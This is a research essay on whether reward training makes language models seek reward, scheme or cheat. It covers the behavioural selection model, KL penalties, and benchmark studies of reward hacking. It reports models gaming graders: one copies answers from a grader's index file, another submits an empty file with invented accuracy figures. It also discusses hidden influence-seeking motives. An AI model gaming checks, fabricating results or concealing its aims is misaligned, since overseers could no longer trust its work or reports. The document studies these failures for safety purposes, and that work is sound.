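The goal of getting reward fits every rewarded task. The *behavioural selection model* is an attempt to work out when training would produce this goal. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, defined as a computation that influences the AI's actions (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. When several patterns lead to equally well-rewarded behaviour, the outcome depends on which the network was more likely to have in the first place, for instance because one is simpler.

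Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which summarises the model, describes three kinds of motive that can score close to the maximum. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward or something close to it, such as selection for release. A *schemer* has a different long-term goal and performs well to gain the influence to achieve it. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Fitness-seeking is simpler than a patchwork, and every environment reinforces the same goal. It also lacks the schemer's extra step of checking whether good performance still serves the long-term goal. Training never uses that step, so it may decay. Cohen and Hutter made a similar argument about a planner hidden inside an imitator, and this argument has the same weakness, since unused machinery decays only if something acts to remove it.

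In March 2026, *Physics of RL* turned the argument about variety into a toy model. Each attempt is either reward-seeking, meaning that the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on that, or relies on skills specific to the environment. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. What the AI learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more effective and the specific skills don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them.

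Adding environments favours habits that carry over between them, as a simplified calculation with the earlier log-odds equation shows. Suppose a reward-seeking habit appears in one attempt in a million, so its log-odds are −13.8. Suppose also that it adds 0.05 to the average reward in each environment until the model masters that environment after 20 units of training. One environment then adds $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ to the log-odds, which leaves the habit below three in a million. If the habit carries over completely, 20 environments add 20, and it appears in 99.8% of attempts. A trick that works in only one of the environments gains log-odds from that environment alone.

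In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate. The threshold roughly follows a power law, which is a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. If that line had a slope of one half, for example, making reward-seeking 100 times rarer would raise the number of environments needed by a factor of 10. If real training followed such a law, removing reward-seeking from a base model would give less and less protection as developers added environments.

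There are good reasons not to apply the law yet. It comes from simulations whose central assumption is that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as specific skills do. The simulations also assume that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve performance at the same task through reward-seeking, which their author calls probably quite unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training may mostly favour general skills such as careful checking and good planning. Reward-seeking would win out only if thinking about the grader added something that those skills don't.

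Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, makes this kind of argument more measurable. Their framework, published in December, breaks the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures, and they tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even when the total amount of computing power stays the same. This makes sense because each specific skill gets less practice, while a general strategy gets practice in every environment. The evidence on whether real training creates reward-seekers is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for an effect reported in an OpenAI model and did not find it in the open model Olmo 3.

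### Ruthlessness, habits and the pursuit of selection

Byrnes thinks that reward training, whatever the reward function, reinforces the relentless pursuit of a high score by any available means, so ability built mainly from reward tends to come with ruthlessness. Ability built by imitation instead comes with roughly human behaviour, which has its own faults but also some decency. Byrnes thinks today's language models are ruthless only some of the time because most of their ability still comes from imitation, and expects more reward training to weaken that decency further, although some techniques can slow this down.

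When a commenter objected in July 2026 that nobody knows how fast the dilution happens, Byrnes agreed that theory can't bound it and pointed to evidence from existing models. The two-strategy equation suggests that the speed varies widely between tasks. Where every exploit is blocked, reward training strengthens honest work. The prediction of general ruthlessness therefore holds only if exploits are common or the habit of using them spreads to tasks where they don't increase reward. Exploits seem likely to be common in long, open-ended tasks, which are hard to check.

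Turner argued in a 2022 essay that a trained agent will not, in general, seek reward, contrary to a common premise behind such fears. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If someone presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations for noticing rubbish, picking it up and putting it in the bin. A clever agent may later realise that it could press the button itself. But it cares about tidying, and pressing the button would train it to care about the button, so it has a reason not to. Selecting for something also doesn't guarantee a desire for it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

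The argument assumes that thoughts about reward are rare when training begins. This was reasonable for an agent trained from scratch, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward functions and graders. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original essay had overlooked this and that the question "still comes down to empirics". The essay had also raised a possibility close to the mechanism in *Physics of RL*, that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward on every task but each specific skill on only a few.

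Turner and Byrnes also disagree less than they seem to, because an agent can be ruthless without caring about reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The assistant might seize control of its reward signal, or it might leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise for ever, on pain of death. The second case fits Turner's account, since the agent has come to value what its reward measured. If Turner is right, the first outcome is less likely, but the second remains a concern.

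Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are plausible, though far from certain, and that wanting reward is only one version of fitness-seeking. A model might want a high score for the whole episode, or only for its current action. It might also want influence over the AI that people end up using, even if that means giving up some reward. These motives often produce the same behaviour in training but carry different risks. An agent that wants a high score for the episode has little reason to seize power if the episode ends after one short task, but more reason if it treats months of deployment as one episode. An agent that cares only about its current action would find it nearly impossible to take over with that action alone.

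Redwood proposes a test to distinguish some of these models. Developers give the model real control over its own training inside an isolated system, and truthfully tell it so. A reward-seeking model should set its reward to the maximum if it believes them. An influence-seeking model should refuse, because it expects the developers to replace any model that fails the test. Turner's tidy agent should also refuse, because raising its reward doesn't put any rubbish in the bin. The health assistant that bullies its user might refuse too. Taking the reward would therefore be strong evidence of a problem, but a model that refuses could be harmless or either of two dangerous kinds.

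Redwood's larger prediction is that developers who notice reward-seeking and keep training until it is no longer visible may end up with a model that has learned to distrust the test, or one that seeks influence and hides it. An exploit that a checker misses still earns full reward, while training removes the exploits it catches. Training would select for hidden motives in the same way. Redwood expects competition to strongly tempt developers to train this way, because a company that finds its model misaligned would otherwise have to release it anyway or fall behind.

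## Whether staying close to an imitative model keeps reward training safe

Developers often compromise by training a model on reward but penalising it for moving away from the imitative model it started as. They hope to gain the skills that reward brings while keeping the model's behaviour close to people's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained only to raise a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors.

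Write $\pi_0$ for the reference model, which is often the model as it stood after SFT, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of departure. The score usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the penalty builds up token by token.

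Imitation learning puts the data first in the KL divergence, which penalises a model for missing things that people do. The KL penalty in reward training puts the model being trained first, which penalises it for doing things that the reference model rarely does. Giving up half of the reference model's behaviour (by probability) adds only 0.7 nats to the divergence, but any chance of doing something that the reference model never does makes the divergence infinite. In practice a language model gives every token some probability, so the penalty rules nothing out completely.

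### What an exploit costs

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective. For a single prompt, take the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, and set it to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

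The solution multiplies each behaviour's base probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Take the exploit from the previous section, which the base model uses in 0.2% of attempts and which always passes, while honest attempts pass 2% of the time. If we treat each strategy as one behaviour with its average reward, the gap is 0.98, and the exploit's share $q$ satisfies

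$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.002}{0.998}\, e^{0.98/\beta}.$$

The exploit overtakes honest work once $\beta$ falls below $0.98/6.21$, or about 0.16.

| $\beta$ | Exploit's share | Divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 6.2 |

Using the exploit every time adds $\log(1/0.002)$, or about 6.2 nats, of divergence from the imitative model, however long the answer is. Over 10,000 tokens this averages only 0.0006 nats per token, which a developer watching the per-token figure would probably miss.

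The idealised training equation gives the same shares after $1/\beta$ units of training without a penalty. So in this simple model, a penalty of 0.2 has the same effect as stopping unpenalised training after 5 units. By the same equivalence, periodically resetting the reference model to the latest version, as ProRL did, lets the exploit grow further. If each stage reaches its optimum, one stage at $\beta = 0.5$ leaves the exploit at 1.4%, but four stages with resets between them bring it to 84%.

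This is only an illustration, and real systems scale reward and penalty differently. GRPO, for instance, multiplies the reward gap by about 7 when 2% of attempts pass. Finding a safe value of $\beta$ therefore requires experiments, such as the UK AI Security Institute's training runs with different penalties.

Treating honest work as one behaviour also assumes that the model can't learn which of its honest answers will pass. If it can, the outlook is better. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the same solution for rewards of 0 or 1, where training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Honest answers that pass are ten times as common as the exploit in the base model, and that ratio stays the same, so the exploit never exceeds about 9% of answers. But on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly, it may have no way to pick out the right answers.

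### What a limit on distance can guarantee

Limiting the divergence from the reference model limits how much more often a model can cheat. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a standard inequality to show that a divergence of $K$ nats changes the probability of any fixed set of bad answers by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is loose for rare behaviour. For the exploit that the reference model uses 0.2% of the time, an exact calculation gives a maximum rate of about 1.1% at 0.01 nats and 25% at 1 nat. Staying close to the reference model keeps cheating rare only if that model rarely cheats and the divergence is very small.

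The penalty also contains no information about which passing answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training record (the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's own probabilities) can guarantee less cheating without losing correct answers, because the record would look identical if the correct answers and the cheats among the passing ones were swapped. Such a guarantee therefore requires someone to audit some of the answers. In a language-model experiment, correctness fell as reward rose, and a correction based on audits reversed the fall.

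The size of the reward's errors matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can keep making the model more useful. If huge errors are more common than that, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. For example, giving a one-in-a-million chance to an output that wrongly scores a billion adds 1,000 to the average reward and almost nothing to the divergence from the base model. The reward models they tested didn't seem to have such errors. A pass-or-fail score can't have them because it never exceeds 1, but the 0.2% exploit works without them.

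Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also make a formal case for the penalty in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer can convey only limited information about what they want, and a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the resulting score causes a catastrophe. But under a mild condition, some combination of score and penalty strength gives a better result than an agent that knows nothing. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because the right amount of constraint beats both extremes. The theorem gives no method for finding the right amount. Its reference policy also knows nothing about the world, so, unlike a language model, it lacks the competence to cause a disaster.

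Limiting how far an agent's actions differ from those of the imitative model may be the wrong approach, since one unusual action can lead to situations that the agent would otherwise never reach. *Correlated Proxies* instead penalises differences in how often the agent and the model visit each situation. In several simulated environments designed to encourage reward hacking, this led to better true performance than penalising differences in actions, which was also hard to tune in some of them.

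### Simple behaviour in new situations

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty is unreliable for an advanced agent even if the people in the data are completely trustworthy. The reference model only imitates those people, so a reward-trained model can stay close to it without staying close to them. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time but otherwise matches them. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so by that measure it is an excellent imitator. A reward-trained model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

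The main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses the universal prior, which favours shorter programs. For any program that has predicted people well so far, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as the first day of 2031, and then predicts whatever actions maximise reward. Both programs fit the data so far equally well. The second program's only disadvantage is its extra length, since it has to describe the event, the reward and a way to search for high-scoring actions.

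If the extra length were 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million. Making the switch would add about 14 nats, once, to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. The agent could then pursue reward without increasing the divergence further.

The theorem shows more generally that whenever an unprecedented event happens, some policy gets as close as you like to the maximum reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below a limit over its whole lifetime. The limit depends on how long a description the event and the reward need, and on a third term that combines the target reward with the probability of everything that has happened so far. The limit doesn't depend on how careful the people in the data were.

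Training the imitative model on more data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent that can wait for reward can imitate people without penalty until such an event occurs, then switch to pursuing reward.

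The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can fit within the penalty, but not that training would find it. Training would rarely sample a one-in-a-million switch (about 20 bits), so reward would have few chances to strengthen it, and a realistic switch would probably need far more bits. The result is more worrying for an agent that can work out a high-scoring policy by planning. The result matters only if near-maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume based on earlier work. They accept that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, so they tested whether parts of the argument hold for a real language model.

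### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In the experiment's simulated conversations, a reward-trained agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral, an open base model, wrote a student's. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model.

The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token for diverging from the imitative model. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the penalty was too small to matter. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore set a hard limit on total divergence of either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the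 others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty student reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies and so increased the reward. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start of these changes, since Mixtral readily continues a silence that has already begun. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used nearly all its budget to move towards silence.

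Another language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

A budget of 10 nats can turn a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed closer to the imitator than to the people the imitator was copying, as their argument predicts. When they doubled the conversation's length without raising the budget, silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with a budget of 20. This happened even though the average divergence per token had halved, so that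 average is a poor guide to how strange the behaviour is.

Silence is a harmless failure, and the agent didn't wait for a new event before switching to it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reward can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, without moving it far from the original model. It is much weaker evidence that a capable model would exploit the same weakness to do something dangerous. A limit of 20 nats is also generous by one measure, since it allows a behaviour with a one-in-485-million probability to become certain.

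### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its retained models of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

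The lowest probability can't exceed the true one as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{demonstrator}),$$

so a budget measured from the cautious imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the cautious imitator gives it zero probability, and no finite budget allows it. A switch to maximising reward in 2031 would be impossible if even one plausible model gave those actions zero probability.

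This protects people only from things that the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator deletes failing tests 0.2% of the time, an agent that always deletes them diverges from the demonstrator by only 6.2 nats. Someone must also be available to answer when the agent stops to ask, although the theorem on queries shows that the questions become rarer. The greatest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several networks and comparing them might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

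Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) present a related but more practical method in *Conformal Policy Control*. It uses data from a policy known to be safe to calculate how far a new, untested policy may depart from it, and provably keeps risk within a limit the user chooses. They tested it on tasks that included answering questions and designing biological molecules. The guarantee limits the risk of harm but doesn't eliminate it, and the method requires a safe policy to start from and a way to measure harm.

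### Steps nobody would have taken

One critic of Cohen and colleagues' proposal objected that it stops working once you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. A defender replied that reward has the same problem. If developers can judge what deserves reward in an unfamiliar situation, they can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be there, so imitation isn't obviously the more limited guide. The critic thought reward extends further, because a person can sensibly reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it gets there by steps the person wouldn't have taken.

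The critic is right about many useful tasks. AlphaGo Zero won partly by playing variations that professionals didn't know, and a strict limit on unfamiliar moves would have held it back. But Go's rules determine who has won, whereas a program that checks for a malaria cure could miss serious side effects. The defender's point is strongest in cases like the malaria cure, where the reward wasn't designed to evaluate unfamiliar methods.

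A penalty can't resolve this, because it depends on how improbable behaviour is under the base model, not on how dangerous it is. In the earlier 20-step task, which the base model completes with probability $10^{-20}$, raising the success rate to 36% requires a divergence of at least 16 nats. Always using an exploit that has probability 0.2% under the base model requires only 6.2. Any limit loose enough for the model to learn the task honestly therefore also lets it learn the exploit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any rule against radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They present their approach as a way to get "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, not the best performance possible.

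### Whether developers still use the penalty

Since Cohen and colleagues described the penalty as standard in leading models, published recipes have moved away from it, at least for tasks where a program checks the answers. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for such tasks. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the penalised objective as standard but sets $\beta$ to zero, citing recent practice. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the reference model didn't fit in memory alongside the model being trained.

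Other recipes keep some version of the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes it in the training objective, but the best strength varied by subject, and a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term measures distance from the version of the model that wrote the latest attempts, so it stabilizes training without keeping the model close to an imitative one.

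The next DeepSeek model uses KL divergence to merge several models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialists, each with reward as the last step. A single student then writes its own answers and is trained to reduce its divergence from the specialists. The formula resembles the KL penalty, but it trains the student to match models that reward has already shaped, so the student may well pick up any exploits they have learned.

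Ackermann and colleagues point out that dropping the KL penalty is riskier when a learned reward model or another language model does the scoring. They propose penalising the size of the reward's gradient instead, on the theory that exploits tend to occur where a small change in the model causes a large change in reward. In their experiments, this worked better than the KL penalty and stopped a small model from exploiting its judge. But the method can't detect an exploit where the reward is flat. Moya and colleagues observe that if a checker accepts every answer, the gradient is zero, so the method makes no correction however many answers are wrong.

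The leading closed developers publish little about their recipes, so some may still use a strong penalty for drifting from the imitative model. Recipes without one usually still clip each update, which limits how far the model can move in a single step but not over thousands of steps. The main limit on total drift there is the length of reward training, which developers have been increasing.

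## Cheating rates before and after reward training

If reward training strengthens exploits, a model should cheat more often after it than before, on the same tasks and at similar ability. Few published experiments come close to making that comparison, because leading developers rarely release versions of a model from both before and after reward training. Researchers instead compare related models, study checkpoints that a company has shared with them, or train small models themselves.

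### Two models from one pretraining run

The closest match among large models comes from Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark. It gives an agent a command line, Python and a folder of files, and assigns it four families of ordinary technical tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, making a program faster, and reconstructing a damaged dataset. Each family has six steps, which the agent does either separately or in chains where later steps need the earlier results. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

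In one task, the agent has to search a 50 MB log for the identifiers of requests that meet certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, noticed an index file meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the script that checks submissions, worked out that the script never opens the model file, and handed in an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Where models showed their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, which often presented the shortcut as sensible efficiency.

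The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, so o3's copied answer counts as both correct and a cheat. It detects exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found 3 false alarms, all borderline. Thaman also found no cheating in 50 unflagged runs. The rules could still miss new kinds of exploits, so the true rates may be higher.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, and trained R1-Zero with reward directly from the base model. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%). Their success rates were similar, at 77.8% and 81.2%, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the 23-fold difference in cheating.

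The samples are small. The intervals are consistent with about 275 scored runs per model, which would mean roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. Two more exploits by V3 would halve the ratio but hardly change the gap of 13 percentage points. Thaman also reports that R1-Zero cheated more in every task family. But a single exploit in the number of runs described would give a higher rate than any of V3's family rates, which range from 0.4 to 0.8%. Those rates therefore can't come from simply counting exploits, so the overall rates are safer to rely on.

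### What else could explain the gap

Thaman calls the comparison observational, because reward training isn't the only difference between the two models. V3's SFT examples taught it to behave as a helpful assistant, and R1-Zero had no such examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from good habits V3 gained rather than bad ones R1-Zero learned. Testing the shared base model would help separate the two. If the base model cheated in 5% of runs, for example, SFT would have lowered the rate and reward training would have raised it. Thaman didn't test it, and a raw base model might struggle to work as an agent.

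The other eleven models extend the comparison to more developers. The table shows ten of the thirteen models and includes results on harder versions of the same tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
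| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

OpenAI's reasoning models all cheated more than GPT-4o, which fits the idea that reward training raises cheating. The two Claude 4.5 models fit it less easily, because Anthropic also used reward training on them and neither used an exploit on the standard tasks. With this many runs, a score of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks as o3, which cheated in 11.8% of runs.

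Thaman explains this by separating models in which reward training dominates from "production-aligned" ones, in which it is part of a broader effort to make the model helpful and safe. On this account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is closer to the first group than its successors are. This is hard to check from outside Anthropic, and it seems at least as likely that the company got better at preventing cheating between the two releases. Either way, R1-Zero shows what reward training can do with little other training, and the Claude models show that a developer can use reward training and still get very little cheating on tasks like these.

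### Harder tasks and better-guarded ones

The harder versions have more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more misleading files. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the available exploits stayed the same. All 13 models cheated at least as often on the harder versions as on the originals, as expected from the earlier comparison of exploits with honest work. The increase for each Claude 4.5 model is too small to be convincing on its own, but the pattern across models is clear.

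V3's cheating rate was more than six times as high on the harder tasks as on the easier ones, while R1-Zero's was about 60% higher. R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as V3 on the easier tasks and under 6 times as often on the harder ones, although the gap between their rates grew from 13 to 18 percentage points. V3, which was trained mainly by imitation after pretraining, still cheated much less than R1-Zero on the harder tasks, but its near-perfect record on the easier tasks poorly predicted its behaviour there.

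Agents also cheated more on longer chains of tasks. Cheating rates were low for chains of one or two steps and jumped at the fifth step. The agent can check its own results through the fourth step, but the grader for the fifth uses data the agent can't see, so the agent has to submit its work without knowing whether it will pass. Thaman thinks this makes the agent more likely to take shortcuts.

Thaman then made cheating harder with four changes to the environment, and tried each alone before combining them.

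| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent really carried out each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| A protected grader with strict rules about format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each change had removed the same share of exploits regardless of the others, the combination would have left about 1.3%. It left slightly less, probably because an agent that finds one route closed often tries another. The models solved 82.8% of tasks in the hardened environment and 83.2% in the original, so hardening barely lowered the solve rate.

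These results show how often models cheat when they have the opportunity. Hardening the environments mostly removes that opportunity, so hiding the answer file doesn't make R1-Zero a more honest model. The same changes could do more good during training by keeping exploits from spreading. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluators keep improving the environments.

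### Whether the model is working for its grader

Counting exploits misses a reward-seeking model that currently believes its grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking directly, by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes to match.

The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, papers and textbook pages until it treats their claims as true. They chose this over describing the grader in the prompt because models can treat a statement in the prompt as suspect. In one version, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python.

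If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or the training may just have brought them to mind. To separate these explanations, the researchers set the grader against another authority. They train one copy of the model to believe that the grader wants some feature $f$ and the developer wants the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. They then give both copies the same tasks and compute

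$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ and $D$ stand for the preferences of the grader and the developer, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the output shows $f$ instead of its opposite.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, however often it uses list comprehensions, because its general tendency to use them affects both copies equally. A model that follows the developer instead of the grader has a negative gap. The researchers also tested the user as the opposing authority, and used a fictional EU regulation as a control that should influence few models.

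They applied this to several checkpoints from one reward-training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap trended upwards from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps in comparisons without the grader, such as user against developer, stayed small and fairly flat. Those flat gaps are evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents or more obedient in general, since either change should have shown up in the other comparisons too.

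The same thing happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy the reverse. These beliefs made little difference to honesty at the early checkpoint but a large difference at the late one.

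A late checkpoint also gave an unusually clear example without any implanted beliefs. It was asked for a random odd number. Its reasoning mentioned stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers and concluded that it should give an even number, and it answered 4.

Nobody knows how strongly o3 is disposed to please its grader, so the researchers validated the measure on models whose dispositions they had some control over. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to reward hack. In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also judged to have learned reward hacking less deeply. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each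 copy sided with the authority it had been trained to flatter.

The validation is encouraging, but it complicates the comparison with imitation. The three flatterers learned by SFT, so a model can learn to work for its grader from demonstrations alone if they show that behavior. An ordinary gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so a change in the gap is more informative than its size.

The o3 result is the best evidence so far that reward training can increase reward-seeking within a single model. But it comes from only one run and compares less reward training with more, without a purely imitative model as the starting point. The run also lacked the safety training that OpenAI's released models get, so it doesn't show how much reward-seeking remains in those models. The result may not hold for every training recipe, since vigji looked for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 and found no such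 effect. Højmark and colleagues cite a related figure from Anthropic, whose monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

### When the demonstrations contain a little cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used small open models, which let the researchers control each stage of training. The task is a number puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 57. The model gets one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both.

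The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic solves the original puzzle, and they never show the model that result. This lets them count exactly how often the model cheats, which means passing the test without solving the puzzle. The prompt makes it slightly less clear that this is cheating, since it asks for edited versions of both files and tells the model that it will earn reward only if the test passes.

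Eight models first received reward training without any extra fine-tuning, though most had already been through their makers' instruction training. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Reward pressure and an open loophole were therefore not enough to make most of the models cheat, at least in a run of this length.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six well-behaved models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do. In roughly 190 of these (about 1.2%), o4-mini had cheated. After this fine-tuning, the models still cheated almost never. Most started to exploit the test within the first 100 steps of reward training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

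The earlier account of how exploits spread helps explain this. Each training step included 256 attempts, 8 at each of 32 problems. A model that cheated at the rate found in its demonstrations would cheat about three times per step, and reward would strengthen the behavior each time, whereas a model that cheated once in 100,000 attempts would do so only once or twice in the entire run.

Neither reward training alone nor SFT on the contaminated data alone made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheat noticeably, but the two together raised its cheating rate to 96%. Imitation introduced the cheating at a rate too low to notice, and reward training then made it the dominant behaviour. When the researchers removed the roughly 190 bad examples before SFT and repeated the same reward training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they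 tried.

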